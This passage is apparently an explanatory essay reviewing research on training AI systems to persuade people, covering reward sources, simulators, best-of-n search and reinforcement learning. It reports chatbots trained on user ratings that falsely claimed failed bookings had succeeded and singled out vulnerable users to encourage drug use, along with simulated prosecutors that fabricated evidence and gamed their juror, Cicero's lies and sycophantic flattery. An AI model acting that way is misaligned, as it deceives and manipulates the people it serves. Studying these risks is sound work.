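The researchers then changed the rewards. In one kitchen, soup earned double if the human partner delivered it, and in another it earned double if it contained only tomatoes. The model therefore had to get its partner to behave differently from the people in the recordings. It trained only on the old games, with rewards recalculated under the new rules, and never practised with a person or a simulation. The training method was conservative Q-learning, a form of offline RL that lowers the estimated value of actions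 outside the data.

Hong and colleagues recruited ten people and had the model play 30 games of 400 steps with them in each kitchen. They tested three other models the same way: one that imitated all the recordings, one that imitated only the ten best, and one that had learned by playing with copies of other artificial players in a simulator. The offline RL model scored higher than all three in both kitchens, under both the original and the new rules. The researchers explain that the imitators could not do better than pairs of people, who often divided the work badly.

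In one game, the model influenced its partner by carrying a plate to a counter near them, then walking off to fetch ingredients for the next soup. The partner, who was holding an onion, dropped it, picked up the plate and served the soup, which the new rules rewarded. Hong and colleagues found no example of this manoeuvre in the recordings, but they did find its parts. People had sometimes picked up a plate by mistake and put it down on a counter, and people had sometimes picked up a plate that happened to be nearby. A method that avoids unfamiliar actions could therefore find the new tactic by combining familiar steps.

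In a second experiment, the researchers tried to change the partner's plans for the rest of the game as well as the next action. Tomato soup again earned double, and players could block each other's way in the kitchens. For each kitchen, the researchers recorded 20 games in which only one player knew about the bonus and so had a reason to steer the other. They trained one part of the model to summarise the partner's recent behaviour in a few numbers useful for predicting what would happen next in the game. The other part chose actions using this summary, which served as a rough guess at what the partner was trying to do.

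The resulting model stood between its partner and the onions only while the partner seemed to be heading for them. Once the partner turned towards the tomatoes, the model went back to cooking. It earned more reward than models trained by imitation and by ordinary offline RL, and more than a version that received the same history without learning to summarise it.

To test whether the model had earned more reward only because it was better at cooking, the researchers paired it and the other models with a scripted partner that always took onions, whatever anyone else did. All the models performed about equally well, so its advantage with people must have come from changing what they did. Rewards also rose between the first and last hundred steps of the games with people, which suggests that people were adapting.

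This is good evidence that a model can learn, from recordings of ordinary human behaviour, a way of influencing people that nobody in the recordings used. It is weaker evidence about persuasion. Leaving a plate where someone will see it is a kind of hint, but standing in a corridor removes an option, which is closer to force. The experiment also involved only ten partners, and the model was helping them score points in a game.

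The kitchen game is also much easier to learn from than conversation. The positions of the players and the food describe the situation almost completely, and the same situations recur, so a model can combine fragments of different games. Two conversations are rarely in the same state, and much of what matters is hidden in the other person's head. A language model could help by treating differently worded remarks as similar, but it may also join fragments that don't belong together. The game gave an exact score at every step, whereas most recordings of conversation have no score. Hong and colleagues say their findings still need testing in settings such as dialogue.

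### Whether voices and faces add persuasive force

Learning from video would be most valuable if voices and faces made a message much more persuasive, but evidence from politics suggests that they add little. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) found that video was only slightly better than text at changing attitudes and intentions, although people found video more believable. The videos were one-way messages, however, so the study did not test whether it helps a speaker to react to the listener's face in a live conversation.

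Many campaigners think that reacting well, and above all listening well, makes people easier to persuade. *Listen for a change?* (Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, 2025) tested this in video calls of about ten minutes, in which professional canvassers talked with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration. The study randomly varied whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser listened attentively and without judgement to the participant's opinions.

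The story reduced prejudice and changed opinions about policy, and the effect lasted at least five weeks. Listening made people think better of the canvasser and think harder about the issue, but it did not make the story more persuasive. Every participant could see and hear the canvasser, so this doesn't show that voices and faces are useless. But it suggests a risk in training on visible reactions, because a model rewarded for smiles and friendly ratings could become an excellent listener without changing anyone's mind.

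Delivery seems to matter more when people are judging the speaker. Hu and Ma used machine learning to measure how positive start-up founders seemed in their faces, voices and words, taking ten images from every second of video, according to VoxEU's *Persuading investors*. Founders who came across as warm and passionate were more likely to get funding, but among funded companies, theirs performed worse. This is what we would expect if investors were accepting weaker companies from charming founders. In a separate experiment, delivery worked mainly by giving investors inaccurate beliefs, which supports this explanation.

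An investor watching a pitch has to decide whether to trust the founder, so a warm voice can seem like evidence. The founder's voice would matter much less if the question were whether a zoning law is a good idea. If this is right, learning from video would help an AI system more with selling, fundraising or fraud than with arguing about policy. The sales-interview study fits this pattern only loosely, because the words predicted more than the delivery did in that study too.

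Speech might even weaken the AI persuaders that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, since they relied on writing a lot, around 1,900 words in an average conversation. At 150 words a minute, speaking that much would take nearly 13 minutes, about as long as the whole typed conversation usually lasted. Listeners can't skim speech as they can a long message, and they might well interrupt it. A talking system would need to choose its best few arguments, so the skills that recordings could teach, such as noticing when someone has lost interest, would probably matter more than they do in text.

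The speakers in the experiment on listening were human, and a generated face could be more persuasive than theirs or merely unsettling. But it would be easier to study. A human canvasser who tries to smile more will probably also speak differently, so researchers can't easily tell which change made the difference. Agrawal and colleagues have built versions of their model with adjustable emotion and expressiveness. With a system like that, an experimenter could keep the words the same, vary the smile at random, and ask people afterwards what they believe.

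## Where the reward would come from: real people, simulated people and user feedback

Most recordings don't include a score for how well each attempt at persuasion worked. Researchers can get such scores from an experiment by varying a smile at random and then asking people what they believe. The second premise of the conjecture is that developers can get these scores cheaply enough to train on them. They could pay people to talk to the system, have a model simulate the person, or use the reactions of existing chatbot users.

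| Source of the score | Cost of one conversation | Wait for the score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid participants | About $3 for ten minutes | Minutes, or months for lasting change | Each answer is noisy |
| Simulated persuadees | Computing time only | Seconds | The simulation may be wrong |
| Users of a product | Almost nothing extra | Hours | Users reward what they like, which may not be what changes their minds |

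The $3 follows from Barnes's assumption that a developer would pay people $20 an hour.

### What it costs to ask real people

Suppose two tactics differ by 1 pp in how far they shift opinion. After researchers adjust for where people started, suppose the final ratings still vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, for reasons that have nothing to do with the tactic. Both numbers are illustrative. If n people hear each tactic, chance alone will typically move the difference between the two group averages by √(2 × 15²/n), the standard error. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

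n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 1² ≈ 3,500

conversations for each tactic. A thousand tactics would need about 3.5 million conversations, which would cost nearly $12 million at Barnes's rate. Even then, if none of the thousand were any better than the developer's usual approach, about 25 would look significantly better by chance, so the winners would need a second test.

The 2025 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, one of the largest on persuasion by AI, had enough participants to test about 22 tactics this precisely. But 3.5 million conversations is a small number for a company with a popular chatbot. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, so it would need one conversation each from 0.3 percent of them.

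Large differences are much cheaper to detect, because the required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. Detecting a tactic's 5-percentage-point advantage over the usual one would take about 140 conversations. Paid experiments could therefore identify a much better tactic at little expense, if one exists and somebody thinks of trying it. They are badly suited to finding hundreds of tiny improvements, which is how reinforcement learning usually makes progress.

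A reward model needs less data on each issue because it can learn from conversations about many issues. Hackenburg and colleagues trained theirs on conversations about 707 political issues, with about 80 conversations per issue. That is far too few to compare tactics on one issue, but a pattern that holds across issues can appear in thousands of conversations.

Lasting change is harder to measure. Roughly 40 percent of GPT-4o's overall effect survived for a month. If the same share of the difference between two tactics survived, researchers would have to detect a difference of 0.4 pp instead of 1 pp. They would need about 22,000 people per tactic to answer the follow-up survey, and would have to recruit more because some would drop out. A month of news and arguments with friends would also add noise. A system that waited a month for results before each round of training could complete only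 twelve rounds a year.

### Training against a model of a person

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, by Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), showed early on that a system can practise on simulated people and then influence real ones. The researchers thought people respond too slowly to provide enough samples for direct training, so they trained a small neural network on records of people playing simple games until it could predict players' choices. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second network, the adversary, which controlled part of the game and earned reward when the simulated player did what the researchers wanted. They then had the adversary play with new people.

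In one game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. Its goal was to make people prefer one square, but it had to place exactly 25 rewards on each, so it couldn't make its target pay more often. It learned to put rewards on the target when the player was likely to choose it, and to use up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to notice. Simulated players chose the target 76.4 percent of the time and the 157 real players chose it 70 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if they had liked both squares equally.

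The method also worked in two other games. In a test of attention, the adversary changed the order of the symbols on the screen and raised the average number of mistakes from 9.5 to 11.7. In an investment game, it returned generous sums in the early rounds and kept more once people trusted it. When the researchers instead rewarded the adversary for an equal split, it steered people towards one.

Simulation made a lot of practice affordable. Dezfouli and colleagues ran 324,000 simulated games to choose among 18 training set-ups for the game with the squares. They paid each real participant a base of 40 cents, so the same number of games with real people would have cost about $130,000 in base pay.

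But the simulation had to resemble people. The researchers also trained an adversary against a standard learning algorithm and tested it on the simulated players built from human records. Those players chose the adversary's target only 58.1 percent of the time, so most of the advantage was gone.

This is good evidence that a few hundred records can produce a useful model of people in a simple game. It is not direct evidence about persuasion, because the adversary controlled payments and symbols and never said anything. A conversation also has far more possible moves than a choice between two squares. George, Iyer and colleagues have since rebuilt the simulated player with only four internal units, in *Attractor Inversion*, to analyse how an adversary steers it.

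### Reading the reward from a simulated persuadee

In simulated conversations, a language model usually plays the person being persuaded. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a training environment called PersuArena, in which the simulated person faces a decision about a topic such as health care, money or work. This person has a hidden reason for resisting: a firm belief, a threat to their identity, a dislike of pressure, or mixed feelings. The model's instructions make it more resistant when the persuader becomes pushy. If the persuader uses a strategy more than twice without making progress, that strategy permanently stops working.

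The persuadee's final decision is a poor training signal because it doesn't show which replies helped. The training method also relies on comparing four attempts at the same scenario, so the final decision provides no signal when all four end the same way.

Liu and colleagues therefore score every turn. After the persuadee replies, their software copies the conversation and asks three yes-or-no questions in the copy: whether the persuader has understood the persuadee's worries, whether it is persuasive, and whether the persuadee feels more open to the proposal than before. A language model assigns a probability to every word it might produce next, so the software can read off the probabilities of "yes" and "no". It then deletes the copy, and the original conversation continues without the questions.

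For each question, the software subtracts the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes". The average of the three results is the persuadee's belief B, which runs from −1 to 1. The reward for turn t is half the change in belief:

r_t = (B_t − B_{t−1}) / 2

If a reply raises B from −0.4 to 0.2, the persuader earns 0.3. Rewarding the change gives the persuader no credit for a persuadee who was receptive from the start. At the end, the persuader also receives a reward ranging from −3 for rejection to +3 for full acceptance, adjusted up or down based on another model's assessment of its strategy.

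A small model trained this way won full acceptance in 52.5 percent of 120 new scenarios. The same model trained without the turn-by-turn reward reached 35.8 percent, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the best model Liu and colleagues tested without such training, reached 25.8 percent. The trained persuader usually asked about the persuadee's concerns before moving on to concrete plans, although nobody had told it to use that order.

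Experimenters could not get the same signal from a real person. Asking three questions after every reply would interrupt the conversation and probably change it, and experimenters cannot erase the person's memory of the questions.

But a persuader can get favourable answers to the three questions without succeeding. When the researchers doubled the weight of the turn-by-turn reward, the persuader still made persuadees receptive, raising their belief just as far, but it became worse at getting them to decide, and full acceptance fell to 30 percent.

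The persuader also worked on language models it had never practised with, winning full acceptance from GPT-5.6 Luna in 75 percent of scenarios and from Claude Haiku 4.5 in 45 percent. Liu and colleagues did not test it on people, so these results are only limited evidence that it would persuade them. Language models learn from similar text, and companies train most of them to be cooperative, so they may share weaknesses that people don't have.

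### Making simulated people more like real ones

One known difference concerns how far evidence changes a belief. Large language models come fairly close to Bayesian updating, meaning that they revise their beliefs about as much as probability theory requires. People often revise theirs less, or mainly in the direction they prefer. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, took equations for such habits from psychology and economics and got language models to follow them. One of the simplest is

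new belief = χ × old belief + (1 − χ) × Bayesian belief

where χ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly a person clings to the old belief. Suppose a juror thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the defendant is guilty, and hears evidence that should raise this to 90 percent. If χ is 0.5, the juror moves only to 70 percent.

The researchers tested this on cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Large models could follow the equations when told to, but small ones needed reinforcement learning, which cut their errors by 26.5 percent on variants they hadn't trained on. Cheng and colleagues then trained persuaders against a mixture of simulated decision-makers. These persuaders changed beliefs by 2.5 to 12 percent more than persuaders trained only against Bayesian ones, even when the model being persuaded was GPT-5-mini, which wasn't used in training.

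Variety in training therefore seems to help, though GPT-5-mini, like the persuadees in PersuArena, is not a real person. The equations also describe only how people weigh evidence, not whether they trust the speaker or have stopped listening. Someone would also have to measure how χ varies among real people.

### How a persuader comes to exploit the simulator

Training the persuader can make a simulator's errors larger, because the persuader starts trying replies unlike those in the ordinary conversations the simulator learned from. Replies that the simulator overrates then become more common, so the persuader's score can keep rising while its effect on real people stays the same or falls.

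A model trained to persuade simulated people may learn tactics that work only on them. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) may provide an example. It had language models play prosecutors and rewarded them according to a simulated juror's stated likelihood of convicting. The trained prosecutors fabricated more evidence, which might also fool a human juror who couldn't check it. But they also used phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief." This seems unlikely to sway a human juror, but it may have worked on the simulated one, which had to report an updated belief after every turn.

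Dezfouli and colleagues kept their simulated players small to limit such errors. They also suggested testing the trained system on people, retraining the simulated players on the results, and repeating. They expected this to work in many cases but did not try it.

A developer could combine the two sources of reward in a similar way, using a simulator to narrow a thousand tactics to ten and then testing those ten on real people. That would take about 35,000 real conversations instead of 3.5 million, and cost about $120,000 at Barnes's rate. The simulator would only have to place one of the best tactics in its top ten.

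### What users reward

People who already use a product can supply feedback quickly and almost for free. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, retrains a model on its users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. At that rate it could do about 1,750 rounds of training in a year, compared with twelve for a developer who waited for monthly surveys. Cursor prefers real users partly because simulating them "unavoidably introduces modeling error."

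Meta has tried something similar with ordinary conversation. Users of its chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these hearts and used it to train the chatbot, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each. The version that gave hearts the most weight received 28 percent more of them than the version that gave them none, or about 1.28 per thousand replies instead of 1. Reliably detecting a change this small takes around 230,000 replies per version. Meta can easily collect that many, but doing so would be very expensive for anyone who has to pay participants.

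The same version also said "bye" in 2.8 percent of its replies, up from 0.7 percent. Users often give a heart to a friendly farewell, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes in every reply of a conversation. Its score for helpfulness fell by 16 percent. Han and colleagues warn that slower signals, such as whether a user keeps coming back, can be much harder to predict from individual replies.

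A heart shows that someone liked a reply, and people tend to like hearing that they are right. Training on approval may therefore produce a chatbot that agrees with its users, which is nearly the opposite of persuading them. But products also record behaviour that persuaders care about directly, such as whether a customer buys something after talking to a shop's chatbot, or whether a visitor donates after talking to a charity's. The second premise seems sound for these tasks, because the reward is easy to collect, arrives quickly and is close to what the persuader wants. It seems much weaker for politics, because chatbots have no record of how their users vote.

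### When approval rewards manipulation

Training on approval can also reward persuasion if users' ratings depend on what the chatbot gets them to believe or do. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used language models to simulate users who rated a chatbot's replies, then trained the chatbot on those ratings and repeated both steps several times.

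In one scenario, the chatbot tried to make a booking, such as a flight, but its booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another, users wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards, so the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users tried it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the second scenario is unrealistic.

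Their most important result comes from conversations that resembled therapy. Some users wanted encouragement to do things like take drugs and rewarded the chatbot for giving it, while the others preferred sensible advice. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while still giving everyone else good advice. Encouraging everyone would not have raised its ratings, because the other 98 percent would have marked it down.

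In this experiment, the system detected which users would respond to which approach without anyone telling it to look. This was easier than it would be with real users, because the researchers had described the susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. They got similar results with other clues, but a real user may give no clue at all. Because the users were simulated, the experiment also doesn't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for harmful encouragement.

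Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of making them. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, and a model that misbehaves with one user in fifty will usually pass a test that doesn't include that kind of user.

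### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI met a milder version of this problem with real users in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing it on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

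The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had weakened its main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

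Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company went ahead because a small group of users who tried the model liked it. But a trial that measures whether users like a model can't show that it pleases them too much.

Later evidence suggests that the problem isn't confined to one update. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that might distort their beliefs, replace their own moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values.

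Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs because of the chatbot. They were well below average when users had acted on its suggestions, which many said they regretted. This makes sense, because people can mark down advice they regret but have no reason to mark down a falsehood they still believe. The figures don't prove that users preferred the distorting replies, since nobody knows how the same people would have rated different ones. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs.

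Companies seldom train on raw ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used it for best-of-n search, picking from up to 32 candidate replies to each of 360 prompts written to invite harmful influence. The replies it picked were about as likely to have such influence as the candidates in general, so using the reward model did little to encourage or prevent harmful influence on these prompts.

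## What reinforcement learning and search for persuasion have produced

A reward from any source is useful only if optimising it makes a system better at persuading people. The conjecture's third premise is that this optimisation would find behaviour more effective than that of the best humans. So far, training and search have made models more persuasive than they were before. The gains have been a few percentage points with real people and far larger with simulated people, though the trained models achieved the larger gains partly by inventing evidence.

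### Cicero, which won at Diplomacy without persuading much

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power on the eve of the First World War. They negotiate before every turn and may lie. The powers start out roughly equal, so players must persuade others to help them get ahead.

In 2022 Meta announced Cicero, an AI system that played Diplomacy against people in ordinary English. Like the system in the conjecture, it combined learning from human records with planning. One part predicted what the other players would do and chose Cicero's moves. A language model trained on more than 40,000 online games then wrote messages to fit the plan. In an online league, Cicero scored over twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 percent of those who played more than one game. The Washington Post described it as adept at negotiation.

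*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Cicero was persuasive. The researchers ran 24 games of Diplomacy in which people filled 69 of the places and copies of Cicero filled the other 99. Before each round of negotiation, the human players entered the moves they were planning, and the researchers read Cicero's plans from its software. A player counted as persuaded if they made a move that wasn't in their plan after another player suggested it.

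People and Cicero each tried to change someone else's move in about 8 percent of their messages. People succeeded in 21.1 percent of their attempts on other people, compared with 10.9 percent for Cicero.

Copies of Cicero still won 20 of the 24 games, compared with about 14 if every player had been equally likely to win. For each of the seven countries, Cicero also ended up with more territory than people playing that country. Its advantage seems to have come from its moves. In 180 further games among copies of Cicero, those that could discuss their moves gained only about 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that count as points) than those that sent random messages, a difference that could easily be chance. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

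The comparison with human persuaders may slightly understate Cicero's persuasiveness, because some of the gap may reflect distrust of machines. Players knew that they faced a machine and could usually identify it by the end of the game. They suspected that 14.4 percent of its messages were lies, compared with 7.1 percent of messages from people, although it broke its commitments less often than people did. But *AI Deception* (2023) gives examples of Cicero's dishonesty, including a promise that contradicted its plans and a made-up girlfriend it mentioned after a ten-minute outage.

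Cicero's success is therefore poor evidence for the third premise. Cicero planned in order to win, and a player can win by moving its own pieces well. A system optimised for sales or votes might likewise improve without becoming more persuasive, for example by choosing easier customers. Later researchers have avoided this problem by rewarding changes in belief directly.

### How much best-of-n search can gain

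In best-of-n search, sending the reward model's favourite instead of a random candidate has an expected gain of

gain = ρ × σ × e(n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects, in percentage points. The correlation ρ between the reward model's scores and those true effects is 0 if the scores are useless and 1 if they are perfect. The last term, e(n), is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard bell curve. The formula assumes that scores and effects both follow bell curves and that the scores are equally reliable throughout.

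For example, the top-scoring reply of 12 will score about 1.63 standard deviations above average. If the scores were perfect, its true effect would be just as far above average. But if the correlation between scores and true effects is 0.3, most of the high score is luck, and the true effect will be only 0.3 × 1.63 ≈ 0.49 standard deviations above average. If true effects have a standard deviation of 3 pp, the gain is about 1.5 pp.

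| Candidates | e(n) | Gain if ρ = 0.3 | Gain if ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.63 | 1.5 pp | 2.9 pp |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.3 pp | 4.5 pp |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.9 pp | 5.8 pp |

The values of ρ and σ are illustrative, and the example treats a whole conversation as one reply. The gains could add up over the turns of a real conversation, unless a second good reply mostly duplicates the effect of the first.

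The gain from search grows in proportion to the reward model's accuracy and to σ, which increases with the variety among the candidates, but it grows only slowly with the number of candidates. Doubling the reward model's accuracy helps as much as raising the number of candidates from 12 to 1,000, which would take more than 80 times as much computing. A developer who wants a much stronger persuader should therefore pay for better data about what persuades people before paying for more candidates.

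A single round of search can't go far beyond what the model already writes, whereas Go programs alternated between search and training. If a persuader gained 1.5 percentage points in each round of such a cycle, ten rounds would add 15 points. But the gains would probably shrink, because training on the highest-scoring replies makes a model's replies more alike, and because the reward model would have to score replies unlike any in its training data.

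### What a reward model added with real people

The largest test of best-of-n search for persuasion is a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers ran three experiments with 19 language models, ranging from one with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. They counted 76,977 participants, but some took part more than once, so these were 42,357 different people. In each conversation, a model argued for one of 707 positions on British political issues. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

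The reward model was a version of GPT-4o. The researchers trained it on earlier conversations, cut off after each turn, so that it learned to predict the persuasive effect from an unfinished conversation. They also trained it to predict other things, such as the person's next message and whether the person would give the latest reply a thumbs-up. This made it less likely to memorise accidental details of the training conversations.

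They then used this reward model with two open-source models, versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. It selected from 12 candidate replies at each turn, which raised the models' persuasive effect by 2.32 pp on average, from 7.3 pp. The effect of the smaller model, which anyone with a good laptop can run, rose from about 6 to 9 pp, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

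The reward model helped commercial models much less. Averaged over the experiments, it added 0.63 percentage points to an effect of 9.8 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models gave more consistent replies, so the reward model had less variation to choose from.

Using the formula, dividing the open-source gain of 2.32 pp by e(12), which is 1.63, gives a ρ × σ of about 1.4 pp. In the third experiment, which tested only commercial models, choosing among 20 candidates added 0.80 pp. Since e(20) is 1.87, ρ × σ was about 0.43 pp, less than a third as large. Matching the open-source gain by search alone with the commercial models would take nearly 20 million candidates for every reply, if the formula still held for that many candidates.

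But Hackenburg and colleagues could probably have gotten more out of their reward model. In each conversation, they told the language model to use one randomly chosen strategy, such as telling stories or citing evidence, so all the candidate replies followed it. A system that could choose among strategies as well as wordings would have more varied candidates, and the researchers expect it would do better.

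*Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2025), a press release about the study, reports that training can increase persuasiveness by up to 51 percent. The reward model produced smaller average gains, about 32 percent for the open-source models and 6 percent for the commercial ones.

### Why copying successful conversations did less

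Hackenburg and colleagues also trained the Llama models to imitate persuasive conversations. To select these, they discarded conversations by the weakest models and predicted each remaining participant's final opinion from their starting opinion, age, politics and other characteristics. They kept the quarter of conversations in which people had moved furthest beyond the prediction. Training on these added only 0.26 pp, which could easily be chance.

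The noise in individual answers may explain much of this failure. Suppose again that final ratings vary by 15 points for reasons unrelated to the conversation, while the true effects of conversations vary by 3 pp. The correlation between how far a participant moved and the true effect of their conversation would then be about 3 / √(3² + 15²) ≈ 0.2. The top quarter of a bell curve averages 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so a model that copied the selected conversations perfectly would beat the average conversation by only 0.2 × 3 × 1.27 ≈ 0.75 pp. Most of those conversations would be in the top quarter because the participant was unusually persuadable. A reward model trained on the same noisy answers can do better because it learns patterns that recur across thousands of conversations.

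A newer experiment seems to contradict this result. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) compared three stages of training on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. The researchers first trained the model on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused to write persuasively, and then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments. Finally, they used preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of arguments for the same claim and trains it to favour the one that moved readers more. They had 835 Americans read short texts on ten political issues. Each person read either neutral texts or texts from only one version of the model.

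Imitating arguments increased the average change in attitude by 73 percent, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations between the two groups. Preference optimisation added 0.03 standard deviations. With groups of this size, however, the true benefit could have been as large as about 0.24, so the experiment is too imprecise to show that this stage was useless. The preference pairs also came from arguments the model had already learned to imitate, so the model had little new to learn from them.

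Imitation probably helped more here because the model started out worse. It had just learned to write like a conspiracy website, so it could improve a lot by learning to write a normal argument, which the models in the *Science* study could already do. It is also puzzling that GPT-4's personalised texts moved people no more than neutral ones did in this experiment, since a single GPT-4o message moved people by 6.1 percentage points in the *Science* study. Something about the texts, topics or measurements in the newer experiment may have hidden real effects.

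### How the gains compare with prompting, scale and personalisation

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured several ways of making a model more persuasive that involve no optimisation for persuasion.

| Change to the persuader | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Replacing the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with the March 2025 version | 3.50 pp |
| Reward model, open-source models | 2.32 pp |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 pp |
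| Ten times as much computing in the first stage of training | 1.59 pp |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 pp |
| Personalisation | 0.43 pp |

The biggest gain came from OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o over those seven months. The two versions are thought to be the same size, so the difference must come from later training, but outsiders don't know what that training involved. General improvements to a chatbot may therefore raise its persuasiveness more than a deliberate attempt to do so has.

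A one-line instruction to provide facts and evidence did about as well as the reward model. Models given this instruction were 27 percent more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that human campaigners have used, appealing to the person's own moral values and drawing out their views before arguing, did worse than just telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

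Personalisation could make a machine much more persuasive by giving each person the approach that suits them. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models people's opinions, their reasons and, in two of the three experiments, characteristics such as age, education and party. This never increased persuasion by more than 1 percentage point. They take this as evidence that people differ little in which arguments persuade them. But a questionnaire may not reveal the differences that matter, and a system that had talked with someone for months could have much better information.

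The researchers also estimated the effect of using all the methods together. A statistical model predicted which combinations would be most persuasive, and the 500 conversations it ranked highest moved people by 15.9 pp on average, compared with 9.4 pp for all conversations. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, the effect was about 26 pp instead of 15. These are large effects for political persuasion, and stronger models have since replaced the ones in the study. But the gain is far smaller than the leap programs made in Go. None of these experiments included a human persuader.

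### More claims, and more false ones

The main feature the persuasive conversations shared was high claim density, meaning that the persuader made many checkable claims. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30 percentage point increase in persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that claim density explains 44 percent of the variation in effects across all conditions tested, and 75 percent among the commercial models.

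Claim density doesn't explain most of the reward model's effect, though. The reward model led the Llama models to make only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 pp each, these would account for about 0.35 pp of the 2.32 pp gain. The rest must come from some other change in the models' behaviour, which nobody has yet identified. This modestly supports the third premise, since it suggests that search can find persuasive behaviour that researchers didn't think to ask for.

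The researchers checked the claims using a version of GPT-4o with web search, whose accuracy ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate. The methods that made models more persuasive usually lowered this share. The reward model reduced it by 2.2 percentage points in the Llama models, and the later version of GPT-4o was 12.5 points less accurate than the earlier one. The 500 conversations with the strongest predicted effects averaged 22.5 claims, of which 30 percent were inaccurate. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average conversation. Imitation raised accuracy by 4.9 points but did not make the models clearly more persuasive.

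The evidence suggests that lying does not make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims and was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. False claims were also not associated with greater persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by AISI, the UK government institute that helped run the study, suggests that models which make many claims eventually run out of reliable facts and start using weaker material.

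If this is right, a persuader with more true facts to draw on might be just as effective without being dishonest. But a reward that measures only changes in opinion would not show developers when accuracy fell.

### Reinforcement learning in a simulated courtroom

Reinforcement learning can keep changing a model as long as the reward rises. Because training on real people is expensive, the clearest results come from simulated conversations.

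The prosecutors that Wei and colleagues trained were small language models. They practised on 1,121 historical cases from the Old Bailey, and the researchers kept another 100 for testing. The prosecutor received a list of the evidence and had three turns to convince the juror, a larger language model. The reward was

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 r_f

where μ₀ is the juror's probability of guilt at the start, μ₃ is the probability after the third turn, and r_f is a score for writing the answer in the required format. The training method, known as GRPO, has the model try the same case several times and makes the attempts that earned more than the group's average more likely in future.

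In the harder version of the game, the juror initially put the probability of guilt at 10 percent and had instructions to demand overwhelming proof. Before training, a prosecutor model with 4 billion parameters raised that probability by 49 percentage points on average. After 100 steps of training, it raised it by 86 points. A model with 8 billion parameters improved from 37 points to 86. The largest possible gain was 90 points, and both trained models left the juror about 96 percent sure of guilt on average.

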